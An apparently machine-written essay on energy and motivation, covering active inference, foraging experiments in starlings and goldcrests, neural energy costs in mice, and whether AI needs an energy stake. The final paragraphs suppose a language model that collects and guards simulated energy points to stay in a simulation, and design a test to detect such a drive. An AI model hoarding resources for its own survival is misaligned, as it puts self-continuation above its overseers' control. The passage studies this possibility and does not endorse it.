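Minimising expected free energy also differs from pursuing what one prefers. Gottwald and Braun point out that it favours plans whose results match the whole preferred distribution, rather than those that produce the best outcome as often as possible. A beach that certainly had food would give the bird a G of 0.11. An unexplored beach with a 90 per cent chance of always having food, and otherwise never having any, would give a G of zero. The bird would choose the unexplored beach slightly more often, though it is less likely to eat there. It would do this even on the last day of its life, when it could no longer use what it learned.

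In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues use expected free energy to answer the dark-room problem. They argue that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period has to be curious now, and that the information-gain term follows from the mathematics instead of being added for the purpose. The bird example supports the first claim. The bird plans for two days and adds up the expected surprisal under its preferences, with no bonus for information. Two days at the familiar beach give a total of 2.41. The total is 1.86 if the bird tries the new beach on the first day, then goes back there if it found food and to the familiar beach if it didn't.

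The example supports the second claim less well. Over a single day, the expected surprisal is 1.20 at either beach, even after the bird has updated its beliefs. G is lower for the new beach because, as Kiefer explains, G's formula uses the beliefs the agent predicts before the observation, whereas variational free energy uses the updated ones. The information term follows from that choice of definition, and expecting low variational free energy in the future isn't enough to produce it.

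In the two-day calculation, curiosity is a way to get food later. But Seth and colleagues were replying to Sun and Firestone, who had given riding rollercoasters and reading poetry as examples of behaviour without such a payoff. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain those examples in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, not a testable hypothesis, and say that specific models can predict things like eye movements. A successful prediction would be evidence for the specific model, but it would be evidence for the principle only if rival theories couldn't easily produce the same prediction.

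Gottwald and Braun object, on more technical grounds, that perception and action together do not minimise a single free energy, except perhaps as an approximation. Variational inference adjusts a belief to fit a fixed target. In the most popular form of active inference, the target includes G, which depends on the beliefs being adjusted, so the target changes with them. Researchers usually avoid this problem by using one free energy to adjust beliefs about states and another to choose actions. Gottwald and Braun also show that treating successive hidden states as independent, a common simplification, can prevent an agent from reaching its goal even in a simple grid world.

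Another version multiplies the preferences directly into the generative model. It does have a fixed target, and Gottwald and Braun identify it as a special case of planning methods that machine-learning researchers already used. But they argue that no first principle determines which way of adding preferences is right. This weakens the claim that a single principle explains both perception and action, though each version could still be a good model of some behaviour.

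Planning also uses energy, which the formula for G does not include. A bird with three options a day has 59,049 possible plans for the next ten days. One could add a penalty for thinking, but finding the best trade-off would itself take thought. Gottwald and Braun suggest avoiding this regress by treating such trade-offs as descriptions of behaviour, not as calculations the agent performs.

### Preferences and beliefs

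Some proponents of active inference say that it replaces desires with beliefs. On this view, wanting coffee is expecting to taste it, and the expectation leads to action because not tasting it would produce prediction error. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that newer versions of the theory have brought desire back. They compare active inference with the view, named after David Hume, that action requires both beliefs and desires. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas an unmet desire motivates the agent to change the world.

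Older versions of active inference rely on predictions that are hard to revise. For example, a thirsty animal predicts that it will drink and acts to make that prediction come true. Junker and colleagues discuss a problem that the philosopher Colin Klein raised for this view. If the animal could easily revise the prediction, a long period without water would teach it not to expect a drink. But if it couldn't, it would keep drinking after learning that the water was contaminated. One could add an exception for contaminated water, but the animal would need a huge number of exceptions. An animal whose desires are separate from its beliefs can stop wanting to drink the water without changing its beliefs about where the water is.

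Models that use expected free energy separate beliefs from preferences. They usually store beliefs about the environment in two tables of probabilities, A and B, and preferred observations in a third, C. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but encounters only blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that the agent's preferences work as desires, whatever the theory calls them, because the preferences guide its choice of plan and change independently of its beliefs.

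Kiefer describes the separate table of preferences as a feature of many simulations rather than a deep feature of active inference, and cites a version that uses the same generative model for prediction and preference. But an agent with only one model faces Klein's difficulty. If seeing blue changes the model enough for the agent to expect blue, it also weakens the preference for red. To keep the preference, some part of the model has to resist the evidence, and that part then functions as a desire.

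Learning preferences from experience doesn't remove the difficulty either. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. If it encounters obstacles more often than its original goal, it learns to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare the agent to a diner who picks dishes at random, happens to order spaghetti slightly more often and eventually eats nothing else. People can dislike a food after one bite, and can expect rain every day without wanting it. Junker and colleagues argue that explaining these cases requires a separate way to learn what is good, which other theories of decision-making already have.

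The free-energy principle might seem to rule out desires, and some proponents infer from it that goals and rewards don't really exist. An organism needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The theory represents this boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of sensory and active states through which the inside and the outside influence each other. According to the principle, any system that maintains itself in this way will minimise variational free energy, or appear to.

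Junker and colleagues reply that this depends on whether minimisation is meant as the mechanism or only as a description. If rocks, oil drops and people can all be described as minimising variational free energy, their mechanisms may be completely different, and the human one may include desires. On this reading, the principle is only a description, and the lizard's drive may simply be an urge to get warm. The claim that minimisation is the mechanism would need evidence that the lizard's nervous system performs it and has no separate state that works as a desire. The survival of lizards isn't enough to show this.

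Even so, active inference can include the limits that living things need and that the resource maximisation principle lacks. For example, a lizard's model can assign low probability to both overheating and freezing, so that temperatures at either extreme are surprising.

### Entropy under constraints

Empowerment, path occupancy and active inference are all attempts to explain why agents explore without an outside reward. Kiefer argues that all three are variations on one idea, that an agent maximises entropy under constraints.

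The constraint in empowerment is control, since variety in the agent's observations counts only if its actions determine it.

For active inference, Kiefer uses a later formula called generalised free energy:

generalised free energy = average G − entropy of the choice of plan.

Minimising this quantity makes the agent vary its plans as much as it can without raising the average G too far. In the two-beach example, the bird chooses its plans with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The average G and the entropy are both 0.90, so the total is zero. If the bird always chose the new beach, the average G would fall to 0.51, but the entropy would be zero, so the total would rise to 0.51. The trade-off has the same form as in Ortega and Braun's theory, with −G as the utility. Kiefer also cites a result that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all plans match the agent's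 preferences equally well.

Kiefer argues that path occupancy has a hidden constraint, so it is not the exception it appears to be. In the simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, agents avoid death because a dead agent can no longer vary its actions or states. But a dead body decays, which increases its physical entropy. If the agent counted that entropy, death should attract it. It avoids death only because someone has already divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states.

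Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could reply that they meant to count only the entropy of the agent's own paths, not that of a decaying body. That definition is reasonable, but it requires drawing the boundary of the agent first, as Kiefer argues. Kiefer also doubts that their experiments show which theory is best, because the agents could see the whole state of their environment and so had none of the uncertainty that active inference is designed to handle.

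The common form still allows very different behaviour. Suppose an agent that strongly prefers darkness can choose one of three rooms. In the rooms with buttons, it presses one at random. Actions and lamps count equally in the figures for path entropy.

| Room | Empowerment | Path entropy per press | Chance of darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |
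| Four buttons, each of which lights one of four lamps at random | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0% |
| No buttons and no light | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the first room, one that maximises path occupancy would choose the second, and an active inference agent would choose the dark room if its preference for darkness is strong enough. Kiefer's unification shows that the three theories have related mathematics. But the agent's choice of room depends on the constraints, which don't follow from the idea of maximising entropy.

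Kiefer also suggests that, on the longest timescale, all agents help to maximise entropy as the universe moves towards thermal equilibrium. In a footnote, he sets aside the difference between thermodynamic and informational entropy, but that difference is crucial for a physical-resource account. The 0.90 nats of variety in the bird's plans would correspond to about 1.2 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin if it were thermodynamic entropy, which is negligible beside the entropy the bird produces by breathing. A bird that made the same choice every day could produce as much physical entropy as one that varied its plans.

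Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that desire requires a system whose thermodynamics directly implement its cognition. Digital computers suppress small physical fluctuations so that their code runs reliably, whereas living things, he argues, use them to generate their actions. On this view, a digital simulation of active inference could have the right formula without wanting anything, and he draws the same conclusion about today's mainstream AI systems.

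This would make the joules matter again, but it is a philosophical argument, not a measured difference between systems that have desires and systems that don't. Depending on thermal motion isn't enough to give a system desires. Heat drives the one-atom engine's piston directly, and a bad setting can stop it, yet the engine doesn't seem to want atoms on the left. Kiefer can answer that the engine has no cognition for its thermodynamics to implement. But then his condition assumes that a system already has cognition, and physics alone doesn't determine which systems do.

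## What animals, brains and machines do with energy

Experiments can settle part of the dispute about energy and motivation. A researcher can change how much energy an action yields or uses, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

For the test to be fair, the researcher has to choose both the time span and the currency (the quantity that the animal supposedly maximises) in advance. A crow that preens for an hour gathers no food in that time, but may fly more efficiently for the rest of the day. Preening can therefore count for or against the claim that the crow maximises energy, depending on the time span. According to Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), most foraging models use the average net rate of energy intake over a long period as their currency, because it combines gains, losses and time in a simple way.

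A fair test also needs a rival account that predicts something different. *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?* reanalyses records of bumblebees collecting nectar from the flower *Aconitum columbianum*. The bees might be maximising their net rate, which is energy gained minus energy spent, per unit of time, or their efficiency, which is energy gained divided by energy spent. Their actual route had a net rate of 0.107 and an efficiency of 11.7. A bee that always went to the closest flower would have scored 0.103 and 11.3. The rate of spending energy was 0.010 for every route considered, so any route with a better net rate also had a better efficiency. These data therefore cannot show which of the two the bees maximise. They also don't single out the bees' route, because four other rules for moving between flowers had exactly the same scores.

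### Birds that choose how to feed

Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, designed an experiment in which the rival predictions differ. Starlings could get food by walking, which uses little energy but yields food slowly, or by flying, which uses more energy but yields food faster. The researchers fixed the amount of flying needed for one reward at 11 levels. At each level, they adjusted the amount of walking needed for a reward until the birds showed no preference.

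An invented example shows why the point of indifference is informative. Suppose a bird can get a 10-joule reward either by flying for two seconds, which uses 6 joules, or by walking, which uses half a joule per second. The table gives the longest walk that each kind of bird should accept instead of the flight.

| What the bird maximises | Score for flying | Longest acceptable walk |
|---|---|---|
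| Gross rate (energy gained per second) | 5 | 2 seconds |
| Net rate (energy gained minus energy spent, per second) | 2 | 4 seconds |
| Efficiency (energy gained divided by energy spent) | 1.67 | 12 seconds |

The starlings' actual points of indifference fitted the net rate much better than the gross rate or efficiency. This is good evidence for the description claim, because the researchers specified the three currencies independently of the birds' choices and two of them failed.

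None of the three currencies explains why the starlings in the same experiment foraged for only a fraction of the time available and rested for the remainder. A bird that maximised its total gain over the day would have kept foraging for as long as that yielded more than resting. Bautista and colleagues suggest that predators may be more of a danger to a foraging bird than to a resting one, but about equally dangerous whether the bird walks or flies. Risk would then affect how long a starling forages but not whether it walks or flies. They also suggest that the mechanism behind the birds' decisions may have been affected because each reward took a predictable amount of effort, unlike food in the wild. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary the danger or the predictability while keeping the energy the same.

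Goldcrests, among the smallest birds in Europe, also switch between methods. *Test of theory of foraging mode* reports that they hover for food when it is abundant, which is productive but tiring, and use less productive methods that take less energy when it is scarce. Maximising the net rate of energy gain can produce this switch. Suppose a low-energy method yields 2 units of energy per hour for each unit of food density and uses 1 unit per hour, while hovering yields 5 and uses 10. At a density of 5, hovering has a net rate of 15 and the low-energy method 9. At a density of 2, hovering only breaks even and the low-energy method still gains 3. The low-energy method is more efficient at both densities, so a bird that maximised efficiency would never hover. If the energy used in hovering doesn't depend on how much food there is, the switch is further evidence for maximising the net rate rather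 than efficiency.

It is weaker evidence that goldcrests want the largest possible surplus. *Test of theory of foraging mode* treats time as a resource that may be scarce, and predicts that birds should use the quickest method when they risk running out of it. A goldcrest that needs a net gain of 30 units a day could get it in two hours by hovering at the higher density, or in three hours and twenty minutes by the method that uses less energy. A bird that wants to finish early and a bird that wants as much energy as possible would both hover. They would differ only after two hours, when the bird that wants to finish early would stop. The resting starlings behaved more like that bird, although nobody has shown that this is why they rested.

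Company can also matter more than the rate of gain. In another laboratory experiment, starlings could feed at two patches. When the patches were alike, the birds used them equally, and a standard model of rate maximisation predicted their behaviour well. When one patch offered company, the birds fed more slowly there and faster at the other, which reduced their rate of gain by about 24 per cent. Given the birds' new feeding speeds, the model again predicted how they would exploit each patch, but it could not explain why those speeds had changed.

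An animal can also change how much energy its body uses. In *Optimal foraging and beyond*, Bautista and colleagues (1998) point out that most foraging models ignore this because they treat everything except behaviour as a fixed constraint. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* reports that when food became unreliable for small groups of starlings in aviaries, the birds gained weight over one or two weeks despite eating less.

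The starlings were plausibly building up reserves in case food ran out, as a defender of an energy account can say. But if they could put on weight while eating less, they had not been storing as much as they could when food was reliable. That fits an animal that keeps its reserves within limits and raises them when the risk of starvation grows. It fits a drive for the largest surplus less well, unless the calculation includes the disadvantages of extra weight, such as finding it harder to escape from a hawk. The experiments were exploratory, so the explanation needs a separate test.

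In dynamic soaring, a bird takes most of its energy from the wind by passing between slower and faster layers of air. *Optimal dynamic soaring trades off energy harvest and directional flight* finds that the best movements for gaining energy conflict with the best ones for reaching a destination, so the bird has to divide each cycle of flight between them. At a wind speed of 10 metres per second, it alternates between the two twice in each cycle. At 20 metres per second, it alternates only once and spends much longer heading for its destination. More available energy lets the bird make more progress towards its destination, but doesn't determine what that destination is.

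### A cheaper way to walk

People normally walk with a step frequency that nearly minimises the energy they use at their speed. Evolution or long practice could have produced this without any part of the nervous system keeping track of energy. *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would give up their usual gait if another one used less energy.

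The participants walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second, wearing motorised leg frames that could resist knee movement. In one setting, the resistance increased with step frequency, so taking fewer, longer steps used less energy. In the other, the resistance decreased with step frequency, so taking more, shorter steps used less energy.

1. With the motors off, participants took about 1.8 steps per second, with a natural variation of about 1.1 per cent from step to step.
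2. The researchers switched the motors on for 12 minutes. The participants kept to their old frequency, although a small change would have saved energy.
3. For 15 minutes, the participants tried faster and slower steps, sometimes in time with a metronome.
4. They then walked as they liked again, with interruptions in which the metronome forced them away from their chosen frequency.

After exploring, participants reduced their step frequency by an average of 5.7 per cent in the first setting and increased it by 6.9 per cent in the second. These changes saved 8.1 and 4.0 per cent, respectively, of the energy they would have used at their old frequency, as measured from their breathing.

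Dislike of the pressure on their knees does not easily explain the participants' choices, because the resistance was lowest at more extreme frequencies than the ones they chose. When the metronome held them at such a frequency and then stopped, they moved within seconds to a frequency with more resistance but lower total energy use. Selinger and colleagues acknowledge that no design can exclude every other explanation. But any alternative would have to predict changes in the same directions and of about the same size.

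This is close to the experiment needed to test the motivation claim for the crow and its whelks. The result supports a modest version of the claim, in which saving energy is one of the things the nervous system controls. It doesn't show that saving energy is the whole aim, because the participants were walking at the researchers' request and would have used less energy if they had stepped off the treadmill.

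The participants also failed to find the gait that used less energy until someone made them explore. Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, likewise note that people on a treadmill don't usually optimise a new gait spontaneously. In Ushveridze's account, a need for energy should make a system look for better patterns, but the participants had that need for 12 minutes and didn't search. One possible reason is that natural variation of about 1 per cent was too small to reveal the saving.

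Once the participants had learned the new gait, they returned to it faster than the body's known sensors of energy use could have guided them. Selinger and colleagues conclude that the nervous system had stored a prediction of which gait would use the least energy. After the motors were switched off, the participants kept the new step frequency for several minutes, although it now wasted energy. The stored prediction was therefore guiding their steps even though it was wrong. Guiding behaviour and being able to be wrong are two of the marks of a representation. A theory based only on the energy they used could describe the waste but would need the prediction to explain it.

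### The energy in a neural signal

The nervous system uses far more energy per bit than the physical minimum. In *The metabolic cost of neural information*, Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998) studied the blowfly retina and estimated that sending one bit across a chemical synapse, where one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules, takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), who also include Laughlin, cite the same paper for a figure of more than 100,000. Since an ATP molecule releases about 20 kT, even the lower figure is nearly 290,000 times the Landauer bound.

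The bound therefore explains very little about how much energy a nerve cell uses. The cell uses most of its energy to pump out the charged atoms that flow in whenever it receives or sends a signal. It could in principle send the same bits with far less energy, so an explanation of the actual figure has to include factors such as speed, noise and the materials cells are made from.

The gap is even larger if information is supposed to be the fuel. Suppose a person's senses deliver a billion bits per second, and an ideal engine extracts the maximum from each one. At 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the engine's power would be

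10⁹ × 3 × 10⁻²¹ = 3 × 10⁻¹² watts.

*Brain power* estimates that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, nearly seven trillion times what the engine would produce from a billion bits per second. For the engine to produce 20 watts, the senses would have to deliver about 830 million terabytes of perfectly predictable data every second. At a billion bits per second, the engine would need more than 5,000 years to store the half joule needed to lift one whelk.

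Ushveridze expects the effect to matter only at the scale of molecules, where researchers have demonstrated it with laboratory information engines. His central mechanism therefore cannot be what motivates animals with nervous systems, whose curiosity he set out to explain.

The remaining defence, suggested by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's hamburger example, is that information is valuable because it leads to food. If so, we can predict that an animal's brain will spend less energy on information when it isn't worth the energy.

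### Underfed mice see less precisely

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, tested one such prediction in male mice. Over two to three weeks, they cut one group's food until the mice had lost 15 per cent of their body weight, and let another group eat freely. They let all the mice eat their fill before each recording so that any difference would reflect weeks of scarcity rather than momentary hunger.

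The researchers recorded the electric currents flowing into nerve cells in the visual cortex while awake mice watched a film of natural scenes. From these currents, they calculated how many sodium ions had entered each cell. Cells use one ATP molecule to pump out three sodium ions, so the ion count gives the energy used. Cells in the underfed mice used 29 per cent less energy. A separate measurement with a fluorescent marker for ATP confirmed that cells in this part of the brain were using less ATP.

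The cells still fired as often as before because they had become easier to trigger. Their resting voltage had moved closer to the voltage at which they fire, and a given current changed their voltage more. Random fluctuations could therefore set them off more easily. A cell in the visual cortex normally responds best to edges at one angle, and in the underfed mice the range of angles that made a cell fire was 32 per cent wider.

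This made little difference to coarse vision. From the activity of the cells, the researchers could still tell an outdoor scene from one in the home cage, but had more trouble telling similar scenes apart. They also trained mice to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. When the stripes differed by 7.5 degrees, the underfed mice chose correctly less often than the others. At 10 degrees there was no significant difference, because the task was easy enough for both groups, and at 5 degrees it was hard for both.

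The saving is about as large as expected if the brain were balancing energy against precision, and it affected fine visual detail but not coarse vision. Padamsey and colleagues also describe earlier research on fruit flies, in which starvation switches off the pathways needed for long-term memory. When experimenters switched those pathways back on, the starving flies could form memories again, but fewer flies survived.

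Another result complicates the energy explanation. Fat cells produce a hormone called leptin, and lower energy reserves normally mean less of it. The underfed mice had much less leptin than the others. When the researchers gave underfed mice extra leptin for ten days, but no extra food, their visual cells became as precise as those of well-fed mice. This means a signal about energy controls the saving from moment to moment, and that signal can be wrong.

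A follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), found that female mice responded differently. Males and females were made to lose the same share of their weight, which required cutting the females' food more.

| Change after food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | −15% | −15% |
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% (not significant) |
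| Rate of ATP use in the visual cortex | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
| Selectivity for angles | −27% | −13% (not significant) |

A prediction based on weight loss alone would have been wrong for the females, although their figures all moved in the same direction as the males' and, with only about ten animals in each group, the experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Female mice tend to lose less fat and more of other tissues, so one could reasonably argue that fat was the right reserve to measure, and the evidence from leptin supports this. But this measure was chosen after seeing the result, so it needs another experiment that fixes the measure in advance, for example by comparing males and females that have lost equal amounts of fat.

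### Hard thinking uses little extra energy

A drive to save energy would give people little reason to avoid hard thinking, because it uses very little more energy than rest. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) reviewed measurements of the brain's energy use in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. They concluded that effortful tasks with a goal use only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting brain, as Quanta Magazine reports in *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025).

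A 5 per cent increase on the brain's 20 watts is 1 watt, so an hour of hard thinking takes about 3,600 extra joules, or less than one kilocalorie. Lifting a 70-kilogram person by five metres takes about the same amount of work. If people avoided mental effort in proportion to the energy it uses, they should find an hour of long division no more off-putting than climbing five metres of stairs.

Scientists disagree about whether mental effort can leave the brain short of energy. *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* argues that effortful tasks add at most 0.2 calories, which the brain can easily supply. But *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes evidence that demanding tasks can use up glucose in particular regions of animals' brains even when blood glucose is steady, and that brain scans of people show local increases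 in activity. A local shortage could therefore matter even if the brain's total energy use hardly changes. Otto (2026) finds no consensus on why mental effort feels burdensome.

Mental effort uses little more energy than rest, so a person who stops wondering about something saves almost none. The brain therefore has little reason to suppress curiosity to save energy. That helps to explain how an animal can be curious on a limited energy supply, but not what it is curious about. Maintaining such a brain takes far more energy than wondering does. Jamadar and colleagues describe brains as balancing complex, adaptive behaviour against energy use. They say that the balance differs between species, and that humans favour complex behaviour despite its high energy use.

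### Machines that save energy

Djordjevic cites Ali and colleagues, who found that artificial neural networks trained under pressure to save energy can develop something like predictive coding. In predictive coding, a network uses its expectations to cancel the predictable part of its input, so that it only has to process the errors.

Subtracting the predictable part of an input can save energy. Suppose a unit's energy use equals the size of its activity, and its input is 10, 10, 10, 12. If it responds to the whole input, it uses 42 units of energy. If another part of the network learns to subtract 10, the unit uses only 2, plus whatever energy the subtraction takes. The network has to predict its input to make this saving, so the result supports Ushveridze's link between prediction and energy in a form that doesn't treat information as fuel.

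Pressure to save energy isn't enough to make a network do anything useful. If the network could weaken the connections that bring in its input, it could reduce its activity to zero without predicting anything. Researchers have to prevent this by fixing those connections or giving the network a task. In a simulation, "energy" is also usually a number calculated from the network's activity, and reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce the electricity the computer uses. Such simulations can show that prediction is a good way to save energy, but not that the network benefits from saving it.

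### Can a machine be intelligent without earning its energy?

Ushveridze thinks a system cannot be truly intelligent without the kind of drive that the Autonomous Turing Machine gets from having to earn its own energy. He calls ordinary AI systems "universal answering machines", which answer other people's questions but have no use for the answers. He would prefer a "universal asking machine", which would look for answers because it needed them.

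By 2026, AI agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. These agents are language models that can run programs, search through files and use other tools. An agent working on a faulty program may guess the cause, test that guess and use the result to choose what to look at next. In a limited sense it asks questions, but it gains no energy by answering them, and the data centre's owners pay for its electricity whether or not it succeeds. Under the energy balance that governs the Autonomous Turing Machine, a machine that gains no energy should stop at once, but these agents keep running.

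If Ushveridze's claim is that machines need an energy stake to solve long and difficult problems, these agents count strongly against it. If he instead defines "true" intelligence as intelligence with a drive of its own, no performance by a machine without one could refute the claim. He also says that genuine intelligence includes the ability to define new problems, which suggests a more interesting claim between these two, that machines without an energy stake will be worse at defining problems than machines with one. To test this, researchers would have to build two machines with the same design and training, make the power supply of only one depend on what it finds out, and compare the problems they pose.

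A profitable company and the AI agents it runs, considered as one system, earn their energy, because the company sells the agents' work and buys electricity with the money. But investors can keep an unprofitable company going for years without its agents becoming any less able. Any drive for surplus here belongs to the company's owners and staff, and the agents can do their work without sharing it.

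Training better explains what these agents pursue. Developers adjust a model to make it more likely to produce the results they reward, such as a program that passes its tests. An agent that keeps working for another hour to pass a test uses more electricity than one that gives up, so saving energy is not its main aim.

Djordjevic's definition of intelligence avoids this difficulty by separating two things that Ushveridze joins, how efficiently a system acquires useful structure and how many environments it can cope with. Efficiency is the gain in structure divided by the energy lost in acquiring it. A model that no longer learns after training scores zero for efficiency but can still cope with many environments. AlphaGalileo's *Thinking Takes Energy* quotes the philosopher Philipp Haueis as saying that machine learning follows different paths because biology doesn't constrain it. Limited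 energy may then explain much about how animals became intelligent without being necessary for intelligence in general.

Having to maintain its own energy supply doesn't make a system very intelligent either. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery is low adjusts its behaviour to its energy supply more directly than any language model does, but it can do little besides clean floors. A smaller battery would make its need for energy more urgent without making it any better at learning how to meet that need.

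Researchers could also give a language model a simulated energy supply, so that every action uses points and the model drops out of the simulation when it has none left. If the model began to collect and guard points, the record of its energy would not show whether it had a drive to survive or was imitating the human-written text it learned from. That text includes many stories about hungry characters and instructions for survival games, so the model could collect points because that is what usually comes next in such a story.

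The researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by calling the vital supply "blue tokens" and adding a second supply, called "energy", that has no effect on survival. A model that hoarded "energy" would be following the word, whereas one that learned from experience to protect the blue tokens would be responding to what kept it in the simulation. Even the second result would leave open whether the model had its own goal of staying in the simulation or was following its interpretation of the task. Testing that would require a task that the model could complete only by running out of tokens.
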